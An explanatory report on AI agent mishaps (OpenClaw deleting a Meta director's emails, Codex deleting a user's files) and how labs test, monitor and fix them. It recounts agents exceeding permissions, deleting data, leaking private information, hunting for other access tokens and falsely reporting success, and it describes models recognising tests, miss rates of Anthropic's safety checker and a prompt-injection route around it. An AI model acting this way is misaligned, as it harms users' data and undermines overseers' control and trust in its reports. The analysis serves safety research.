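Models can also usually recognise a planned test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The format of conventional tests often made them recognisable, for example when a task resembled an exam question or asked for a file called `solution.py`.

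This doesn't prove that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) notes that the distortion could go either way. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it mistakes a real system for a toy one. Because of the second possibility, a destructive act in a test doesn't prove that the model would do the same to a real disk.

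OpenAI noted that the absolute rates for Sol were low and that the severity levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It added that its staff commonly use the highest reasoning settings, which may make Sol more persistent, and that instructions stressing persistence can make the problem worse. The company therefore treats the results mainly as evidence about risks inside OpenAI, not as a measure of safety for its customers.

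That last caveat applies less to Shumer than to an ordinary customer, because he was running Codex in a highly autonomous mode on a cleanup task. The experience of OpenAI's own engineers may therefore have been a good guide to what could happen to him.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI published these findings on 26 June 2026, when it gave a small group of trusted partners early access to the models. It made the models generally available on 9 July, and Shumer lost his files the next day. The company therefore had evidence at least two weeks before his accident that its agents could delete things users never meant to lose.

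OpenAI probably didn't know about the specific error with `$HOME`. Its monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment, and a model that misplaces a quotation mark may write innocent reasoning about removing a temporary folder. OpenAI's staff also normally run Codex in a sandbox, which could have kept the company from noticing the fault by blocking the same command before it reached anyone's home folder.

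But OpenAI didn't need to know the exact error to reduce the danger. After the deletions it updated its documentation for developers, steered users towards safer permission modes and added safeguards, according to The Decoder. In August it introduced a check on what a deletion command will delete, which is as sensible a response to the three virtual machines as to Shumer's Mac. Internal use had found this type of fault, but OpenAI didn't do enough about it before release.

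OpenAI disclosed the model's greater tendency to go beyond what users intended in the first main point at the start of the card, and it advised people to supervise long coding sessions. It also called the behaviour a major focus of research for future models. These are reasonable steps, but a warning in a long technical document reaches few of the people who will turn on full access, and the research won't protect users of this model.

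Even if "absolute rates remain low", incidents can become common after a release because customers run many more sessions than staff do. Suppose, as an invented example, that one session in 100,000 destroys something important. A company whose staff run 20,000 sessions a week would see this about once every five weeks. If customers run ten million sessions a week, it would happen about 100 times a week. A rate that seems tolerable inside the laboratory can still justify changing the product before release.

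### Anthropic's 17% and 5.7%

Anthropic tested auto mode's checking model, which is meant to block dangerous actions, on both real and artificial cases. The model let through 17% of the 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions, or about nine, a rate Anthropic called "the honest number". It let through 5.7% of the 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

That rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, compared with about 4% to 7% for the artificial set. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true rate for real overeager actions could be anywhere from slightly above the rate for artificial leaks to several times as high.

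The two sets differ in kind as well as origin, so the gap between them doesn't show that artificial tests make a safeguard look three times better than it is. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown server rarely follows an instruction that could be mistaken for permission.

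Anthropic would need to test the checking model on artificial overeager actions or on real data leaks to separate the effect of a case's origin from the effect of its kind, and it published neither comparison. Invented tasks full of vague permissions might have been just as hard as the real ones. But Anthropic may have learned from the real cases that consent was the difficult part.

Even the 17% could be too optimistic. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage of the check and to choose between designs, so the finished product may do worse on new actions. The collection also includes only overeager actions that someone noticed and judged to have gone too far, and these could be harder or easier for a model to recognise than the ones nobody noticed.

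Real use also showed how often a stricter check would block ordinary actions. The checking model has two stages: a fast filter, then a more careful review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the real overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The second stage cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. A test set of only dangerous actions can't measure this trade-off, because a check that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and recommends it as a replacement for having no checks at all.

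### Six agents and twenty researchers

Researchers can reproduce some of the messy conditions of real use without risking anyone's real inbox. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, the same software Yue used, and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and storage and an unrestricted command line, and some had administrator rights. They communicated through email and Discord, a chat service. Participants could ask the agents for anything and were encouraged to try to break them.

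In one case, a researcher told someone else's agent, Ash, a secret (a fictional password) and later pressed Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. It suggested weaker remedies and eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which the researcher approved twice. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which disabled its own email, and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

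A formal evaluation might easily have missed this. A test designer would probably have given Ash a working delete tool, so the agent would never have looked for a drastic alternative. A tester who scored only the agent's closing message would have recorded a success. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task but the state of the system contradicted the report. Shlegeris's agent did the same when it reported a successful upgrade.

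Other agents gave private information to people who had no right to it. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, sent it with the number, bank details and medical information included. Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be short of time, though most of them had nothing to do with that person. The agents also refused some requests, such as one to help fake an email's sender, and resisted some attempts at manipulation.

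Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. They wanted to show that such failures can happen and didn't estimate how often they do, so their results can't establish whether Claude is safer than Kimi or how risky OpenClaw is for an ordinary user. Some failures may also be due to the state of the software, since scheduled tasks often didn't run and the team had to install many tools by hand.

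The study is also only partly evidence about everyday use. It resembles everyday use mainly in its setting, where the tools were half-finished, several people gave instructions, and the agents kept running from one day to the next. Its purpose is closer to that of a planned test. Many of the failures required someone to spend two weeks trying to trick a colleague's assistant, which most people don't do.

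### What casual use is unlikely to find

Deliberate attackers test parts of a system that ordinary users never touch. An engineer who uses an agent to fix software has no reason to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards across many requests. Engineers could code with an agent for years without incident and would still learn little about whether such a prompt exists.

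The same is true of prompt injection. OpenAI runs known attacks against each new model. The score for resisting attacks through search and other tools rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for Sol. A user who has never been attacked has no comparable record, and a drop in reported attacks could mean only that attackers had turned to other targets.

Planned tests are also needed to check the monitoring of everyday use. OpenAI reserves severity 4, the top level, for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Nothing Sol did has reached this level, and only artificial cases designed to check the monitor have ever triggered it. Without those cases, a lack of severity 4 alerts could mean either that no such action had occurred or that the monitor couldn't recognise one.

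Some high-stakes behaviour appears only when testers give a model a dangerous task and loosen its safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests of this kind, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Sampling everyday use can't replace such tests, however large the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but old conversations still won't include the new jobs people will give a model that can do things its predecessor couldn't. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to invest in tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

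Everyday use is most valuable for finding failures that are too unexpected for a test designer to think of but common enough for users to run into. Once someone has described such a failure, a laboratory can write a test for it and run that test on every later model. Near misses and refused commands provide much of the same information as accidents, so the laboratory doesn't need to wait for an accident.

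Outsiders have much less data to work with. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. That is good enough for a rough check on a chatbot, but they didn't test whether public data would work for agents, whose sessions depend on files and systems that a transcript doesn't contain. For now, outsiders who want to know how agents fail in real work depend mainly on what the companies choose to publish and on users' stories.

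## How accounts of mishaps spread and change

Most people hear about a mishap secondhand, and the story changes as it spreads. Yue's accident is the easiest to trace because her own words survive and many people repeated them.

### From Yue's post to a conference stage

Yue's post is dated 23 February 2026, though it was probably still Sunday evening in California. Anyone can compare later versions with the copy Willison made that day.

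Yue had already simplified the story herself. In her first post, the instruction was "confirm before acting". When she explained the accident, she quoted a stricter one: suggest what to archive or delete, then do nothing until told. She also wrote that the agent was "deleting your inbox", but the most drastic command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and a list of messages to keep.

News coverage soon dropped these limits. Gizmodo reported Yue as saying that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox", although "entire" doesn't appear in the posts Willison copied. Some headlines also went further than their articles. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes a completed deletion, but in the article the agent only "started wiping" the inbox. The headline of 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* also describes a deleted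 inbox, while the article's first sentence describes a scramble to stop the deletion.

By early March the headline version had reached the main stage of the Mobile World Congress, where, according to Ahmed, Crawford said Yue's agent had "deleted her entire inbox". Crawford also called Yue Meta's head of AI safety, though she was director of alignment in one division. On 8 March, Krebs on Security wrote more accurately that the agent "suddenly began mass-deleting messages". But "suddenly" makes the deletion sound unrelated to the task, and Yue had asked the agent to pick out mail to delete.

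The figure of "hundreds" of lost emails seems to come from the agent's own apology. After Yue killed the agent's processes, she asked it what had happened, and in a reply quoted by The Daily Star it wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" her mail. If the figure does come from that reply, it is the agent's own estimate, and agents can be wrong about what they have done, as Shlegeris's was. Archiving also only moves a message out of the inbox, so an unknown share of those emails was never deleted.

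Windows Central left out the archiving and referred to "bulk-deleting hundreds of emails". On 24 February, Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the number at more than 200. IBTimes UK reported that Yue watched "thousands of messages" vanish. It also described them as professional correspondence, whereas Tom's Hardware reported that the inbox was personal.

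Some retellings also changed the cause. IBTimes UK took Musk's joke about "root access" literally and wrote that OpenClaw works by gaining the highest level of control over a computer. But Yue's agent needed only permission to trash mail in her account. A reader who believed the article might remove the agent's administrator rights but leave its email access unchanged.

The strangest version came from Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarised a TechCrunch story on 24 February. In its summary, the agent sends Yue dozens of unwanted emails over several hours, apparently after obtaining her credentials without consent. According to TechCrunch's headline, the agent ran amok on her inbox, which could mean spamming as well as deleting, so the summary may be based only on the headline. One news aggregator labelled the story satire after a reporter had written that it read like satire.

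Retelling the story also added useful information. Tom's Hardware collected advice from people who had replied to Yue, such as putting the rule in a memory file that survives compaction, or running a second agent to watch the first. They also told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. Yue had written "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the software recognises only the bare word, this could explain why neither message worked, which is the main technical question her posts leave open. Someone could test this in a few minutes, but the summaries in both of the large incident databases don't mention the hard-coded response.

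### Shumer's post and Meta's internal report

Yue's post had close to 10 million views by 5 March, according to Ahmed. Shumer's post about his deleted files reportedly had 4.5 million. Accounts of his case had better evidence to draw on, because writers could quote the exact command and a public explanation from OpenAI. OpenAI could also correct a journalist who got the cause wrong. In Yue's case, the only explanations came from her, the agent and strangers.

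There was no first-hand public account of the Meta forum accident, which became known only because The Information saw an internal report. Other outlets had so little information that they could blame different parties for the same accident. The Decoder blamed "a rogue AI agent" in its headline, while ITPro's headline was about an engineer who had trusted an agent's advice. Readers outside Meta can't settle the question by checking the original report, as they can with Yue's posts or Shlegeris's log.

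### How two databases record a case

The OECD's AI incident monitor takes its cases from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events about AI into incidents (an AI system led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could have) and unrelated events. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD does not verify the facts independently.

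Yue described the accident, journalists retold it, and a model condensed their articles, so the monitor's summary is at least third-hand. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), dated 23 February, records that the agent "deleted hundreds of her emails" and classes this as actual harm to property. It lists workers and business as the affected groups, although the inbox was apparently personal.

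The entry's biggest change is to the cause. It describes the agent as "ignoring a critical safety rule set by the user" and doesn't mention compaction. On Yue's account, the rule was no longer in the model's context when it began deleting, so the model could not have ignored it. Someone who used the entry to study why agents fail would classify the case as disobedience, when lost context might be the better label.

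The AI Incident Database works more slowly and relies on human editors. It normally requires an outside report of an incident. Its editor Daniel Atherton handled Yue's case, which became *Incident 1542* (2026) on 18 June, almost four months after the event. The entry attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue, but according to its title, the agent only "reportedly" tried to delete her emails. This is too cautious, since both Yue and the agent described emails that were already gone.

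The AI Incident Database records a later case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a "variant" of the first, and doesn't require separate press coverage for it. This keeps the list short but makes it a poor guide to how often something happens, because a hundred similar deletions could be listed under one incident number.

The OECD's monitor can also err in the other direction. It adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. Five days after the entry on Yue, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) again recorded OpenClaw deleting emails, and added that it had deleted hard drive data and had a security flaw. On 27 March, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) turned a study of nearly 700 cases, including Yue's,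 into a single new entry. The monitor may therefore have counted Yue's mishap three times while grouping hundreds of other people's into one entry.

### Counting the reports

The number of reports attached to a case is a poor measure of how widely people discussed it. The AI Incident Database lists one report for Yue's accident, an article in Business Insider, although a post about it had almost 10 million views. It lists two for a case from April, in which an agent trying to book gym classes found that it could cancel other members' reservations and removed someone from a waiting list.

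*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the study behind the OECD's March entry, is a better comparison. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected posts on X about agents and chatbots misbehaving and counted how many described the same event. The UK AI Security Institute funded the prototype.

| Incident | Posts | Days between first and last post |
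| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| OpenClaw deletes Yue's emails | 112 | 17 |
| Claude deletes a home folder | 11 | 90 |
| Claude destroys a live website's infrastructure | 8 | 6 |
| Google's Antigravity deletes a whole drive | 7 | 32 |
| An OpenClaw agent attacks a programmer in a blog post | 6 | 3 |

Yue's story drew ten times as many posts as the next most discussed one, though she probably lost less than the person whose entire drive was deleted. The counts include only posts that passed the study's filters, so the real totals were higher. Data collection stopped on 12 March 2026, before the news of Meta's forum accident and months before Shumer lost his files, so neither case has a comparable figure.

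### Nearly 700 incidents from X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted to know whether "scheming" occurs outside laboratories. They define it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. But they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which is misaligned or covert but not necessarily both, so an agent that openly deletes something against the user's wishes can qualify.

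The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored at least 5, the level at which scheming-related behaviour should be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error.

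After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. Almost three-quarters scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the top case, the agent in the last row of the table wrote a post shaming a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Most of the harm across the collection was limited or easy to reverse.

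To check the scoring, the researchers had two human experts rate 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. Claude therefore applied the rubric about as well as a person would. The agreement doesn't establish that the incidents happened as described, because the experts and Claude saw only the posts and screenshots, not the users' machines.

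Merging duplicates removed 197 posts, 111 of which repeated Yue's story. Without this step, her accident would have made up an eighth of the total.

The merging was imperfect. Software grouped similar posts, and the researchers then reviewed every group of three or more, apparently with help from Claude, which they list as the tool for "manual review". They split one group of five posts about Replit, a company that makes a coding agent, into five incidents. They described one of these posts as a round-up of several agents' mistakes, another as a later report of a database deletion, and another as a follow-up to a report already in the group. A few extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but the researchers didn't review the groups of two.

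Yue's case also shows how hard it is to classify these incidents. The researchers list it first among their examples of misalignment and describe the agent as "explicitly ignoring" her commands to stop. Yet they include failure to recall instructions among the ordinary explanations for unwanted deletions, and that is the explanation Yue gave. It is also unclear whether her commands ever reached the model.

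Some of the study's other examples also leave out doubts. It attributes the outage at Amazon to Kiro deciding to delete and recreate an environment. It adds that full details are not public, but doesn't mention that Amazon blames the engineer's access rights. It also puts a loss from an agent's cryptocurrency wallet at about $270,000. This looks like the same loss that Landymore reported as $450,000. The token's price fell by 60% afterwards, so the figure may depend on when it was calculated.

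### A fivefold increase, and what became of it

The study's most quoted finding is that the number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so a general increase in complaints about AI can't explain the rise in incidents.

However, more people were probably running agents by the end of those five months, since OpenClaw and several new coding models had come out in that time. People may also have become more willing to post screenshots, perhaps because they had seen posts like Yue's get so much attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and that they can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many sessions there were.

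They acknowledge other limits too. X has many users who work in technology, so coding agents are probably over-represented. Company engineers often can't share transcripts, and less technical users may not realise anything unusual has happened. Screenshots are also easier to fake than links to shared chats. The researchers recommend checking such posts against experiments and developers' internal monitoring.

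Some news coverage left out these cautions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gave the sample as "over 18,000 transcripts", about a tenth of the real figure, and called all the incidents "scheming". The news site Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were scheming against users nearly five times as often as in October, treating a rise in reported incidents as a rise in the behaviour itself. It also described the study as crowdsourced, though nobody had asked the users to contribute anything. Systematic collection had corrected the distortion caused by 112 posts about a single inbox, but journalists then introduced new distortions.

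### What people do with the stories

Some researchers, including Shaffer Shane and colleagues, have used viral mishaps as evidence, but none of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* came from a viral post. The list covers cases in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

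One advantage of METR's choice is that a developer can usually see the model's reasoning and the full record of a session, which helps in judging whether an action was deliberate. Yue attributes her own mishap to a forgotten instruction, so it would be a doubtful candidate for inclusion. But METR depends on what companies notice and disclose, and it warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that they missed or didn't disclose. It also had to grade some cases from very limited published descriptions, so an official source doesn't always give more detail than a screenshot.

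Developers sometimes change their products after a public complaint. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that a widely shared post about Replit forced the company to update its agent, and OpenAI also changed Codex after public complaints. In both cases, the complaints were about the company's own product, and the company had paying customers to reassure. The clearest change after Yue's accident was much smaller. Her agent replied that it would add her request as a permanent rule, and it edited its memory file, which might protect her inbox but would not protect other users.

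It is unclear whether her story led OpenClaw's developers to change how the software handles compaction or messages telling it to stop, or whether users became more careful. Tom's Hardware collected sensible advice, but nobody seems to have measured how many readers followed it. The ten million views don't measure that, because a view may last only a second. Suitable evidence would be the share of OpenClaw users with read-only mail connections before and after 23 February, or a survey of people who remembered the story.

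Many people simply enjoyed the joke. Musk's picture of an ape receiving a rifle contains a warning about giving agents too much access, and it probably reached people who would never read about compaction. But it doesn't help someone who has already decided to connect an inbox and wants to know which setting to change. One reader of Tom's Hardware suspected that Yue had staged the episode for publicity, since OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, had just hired OpenClaw's creator.

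The accident doesn't seem to have reduced Meta's enthusiasm for this kind of agent. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, relayed a September report by Wired that the company was encouraging staff to use its own OpenClaw-like platform, even as it eased off an earlier push to use as much AI as possible. An in-house agent could have limits that OpenClaw lacked, so this isn't evidence that Meta ignored Yue's accident. It is not publicly known whether the accident influenced the new tool's design.

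## How laboratories turn mishaps into records and fixes

A mishap can make agents safer only if someone with the power to change something hears about it and acts. For an AI laboratory, Reason's learning culture comes down to eight steps, and the process can break down at any of them:

1. Notice. A person or a monitor sees that an agent has caused harm or nearly has.
2. Report. Whoever saw it tells someone with the authority to act, even if that is embarrassing.
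3. Record. The organisation writes down what happened and saves the session log before anyone deletes it.
4. Classify. Staff sort the event by severity and type, so that they can recognise the tenth case of its kind.
5. Find the cause. They work back from the harmful command to the conditions that allowed it. There are usually several.
6. Fix. They change the model, the harness, the permissions or the rules for staff.
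7. Test the fix. They recreate the mishap, try variations on it and check later whether it has happened again.
8. Tell others. Customers, other laboratories and outside researchers learn enough to protect themselves.

Customers may notice a fix, but the log and the discussion of causes normally stay inside the company. A company may do any of these steps well without publishing anything about it, so outsiders can judge only what it has shown.

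### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its mishaps. The three incidents described at the start come from its internal log: the deleted remote branches, the uploaded access token and the migration attempted on a production database. Anthropic has also published five examples adapted from the log, including the cancelled job and the skipped release check.

In another example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches in the remote repository, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In the last example, an agent tried to share a debugging script through GitHub Gist, an outside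 service, although the user might have considered the script confidential.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the log or explain who writes the entries. Some of the 52 overeager actions it collected for testing were ones that employees had refused to approve, which suggests that it notices some mishaps through refusals. A refusal can serve as a near-miss report. The employee only has to click "no" and has nothing to confess, so the fear of blame that discourages nurses and air traffic controllers from reporting hardly arises. This works only if the company collects the refusals and somebody reads them.

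This source may now be producing fewer reports. Claude Code runs in auto mode by default inside Anthropic, so employees see fewer prompts to refuse. Records of what the checking model blocks can partly replace these refusals as a source of reports, but they omit any dangerous actions the model allows. To find those, Anthropic needs people or other monitors to review sessions afterwards.

### From logged cases to rules and tests

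Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by four causes: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. It wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it tests for them before each release.

The categories can be hard to apply. Anthropic attributes the deleted remote branches to overeagerness but also says that the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake. The agent that picked the job with the most similar name may have believed it had found the right one. An investigator can't separate the two causes from the command alone and has to work out what the agent had understood.

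Auto mode avoids this difficulty because it blocks dangerous actions whatever their cause. The checking model works from more than twenty default rules about what to block. Anthropic doesn't match log entries to rules, but most of its published examples have a close counterpart among the rules.

| Logged case | Default rule that would cover it |
| :--- | :--- |
| Searching settings files for other access tokens | Don't scan stores of credentials for usable tokens |
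| Sharing a script through an outside service | Don't send data to a service the user never specified |
| Trying to delete the job with the closest name | Don't modify shared jobs that the agent didn't create |
| Retrying a release with the check switched off | Don't skip safeguards on shared infrastructure |

A user can still authorise some of these actions, but the checking model has to find that authorisation in the user's own words. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised.

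The logged behaviour also influenced what Anthropic shows the checking model. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool output, the model did worse on the collection of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer text was harder to read and gave the agent more chance to justify itself. When the model saw only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on showing it the commands and the user's messages.

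Anthropic changed the design of a product because of behaviour that employees had seen in real work, which is good evidence of a learning culture. It also published an unsolved problem, a 17% miss rate on those same cases. It had tried rewording the checking model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

But the log examples have no dates, and most leave out the outcome, so readers can't tell how long Anthropic took to act on them or whether the same thing happened again.

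### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode began as a research preview that users had to turn on. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they weren't approving everything out of habit. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

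To find out whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the research vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

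The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Based on these figures, asking a typical user to approve the commands that auto mode allows would add very little safety.

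The study also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so most testers approved the command even while they were fresh. They may not have read it, understood it, or cared what happened to a test environment. The last possibility is the main reason for caution in applying the result to real work, because a programmer with years of work on the machine has more to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

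The comparison may also favour auto mode because a clearly dangerous command in an unrelated task is easier to recognise than one that partly matches the user's request, and auto mode has more trouble with the second kind.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these percentages aren't accident rates. Users who chose auto mode may also have had different work or habits.

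### Testing the fix from outside

The strongest evidence that Anthropic tests its fixes comes from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the checking model had missed. Anthropic then improved the model, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public.

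Apollo tested the new version of the checking model on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the model to the hidden attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

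When Willison (2026) reported on the change in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Those claims rest on an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode can't explain most of that result, since the average success rate against the latest Claude models in bypass mode was only 0.09%. Willison described an attack he thought might still work. A software package could tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running its tests, and that tool could secretly steal data. The command would look like routine setup, and he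 couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. He concluded that agents should run without access to anything that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

That advice applies to mishaps too. A checking model that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets the other 11% through, but even then an agent can't delete a file it has no access to. Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems.

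Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by choosing a role with full administrative control.

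The attempt to publish the report closely resembles the script sharing described in the earlier log entry. Claude therefore still sometimes improvised in the same way, but a safeguard now prevented the leak. A company that judged its progress only by completed accidents would miss that the tendency remained.

Anthropic had reasons besides safety to make auto mode the default. It reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25% more pull requests. A safeguard that also speeds up work is easier to adopt, so this decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a fix made its product slower. Much of what the public knows about the log comes from articles promoting the feature. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is less flattering, as it discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during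 tests.

### OpenAI before the file deletions

Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the session. To train GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions for Codex to ask about such conflicts, and developed a new test of destructive actions to check whether the training had worked.

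This process runs from noticing a problem to testing a fix, but the problem was agents undoing a user's edits. A fix for that won't necessarily stop an agent from deleting a home folder it has mistaken for a temporary one.

OpenAI could also see much of what its own staff's agents did, because it uses Codex logs internally. These logs can include the user's prompts, approval decisions and the results of commands. An ordinary security log might show only that a program deleted a folder, while a Codex log can also show what the user asked for. Investigators need that information to tell an overeager action from an authorised one.

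Customers' accidents were harder to see, but some users had complained. Months before OpenAI's July statement, a user described in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex instead deleted about 700 GB of files across the main drive. The user accepted part of the blame, warned others about full access and suggested safeguards for deletion commands. A similar safeguard was missing in the error on Shumer's Mac, though the technical cause may have been different.

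A competitor's product had failed similarly in December 2025, when Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. According to Claude's explanation, reposted by Willison (2025), the command listed three project folders for deletion and ended with `~/`, shorthand for the user's home folder. Any company with a coding agent could have used this as a test case.

By April 2026, OpenAI had also warned that frustration with approval requests leads users to turn off protection by switching to full access. The warning appeared in an article on Auto-review, which automatically checks actions outside the sandbox. In one example from the article, 720 actions would have interrupted the user. Auto-review rejected seven of them, and Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped for the user in three.

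OpenAI therefore had a safeguard that caused few interruptions, and it knew why people might choose full access instead. It had already recognised this risk when it pointed out that most of the deletions had happened with full access on and Auto-review off.

### The promised post-mortem

Sottiaux said in a July statement, which Willison (2026) reposted on 16 July, that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company called such file deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode. It promised extra safeguards and a post-mortem, a written account of what went wrong and why, in the coming days.

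Sottiaux published a follow-up in August, which may have been the full post-mortem OpenAI had promised. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises it. The stated cause was the same as in the July statement.

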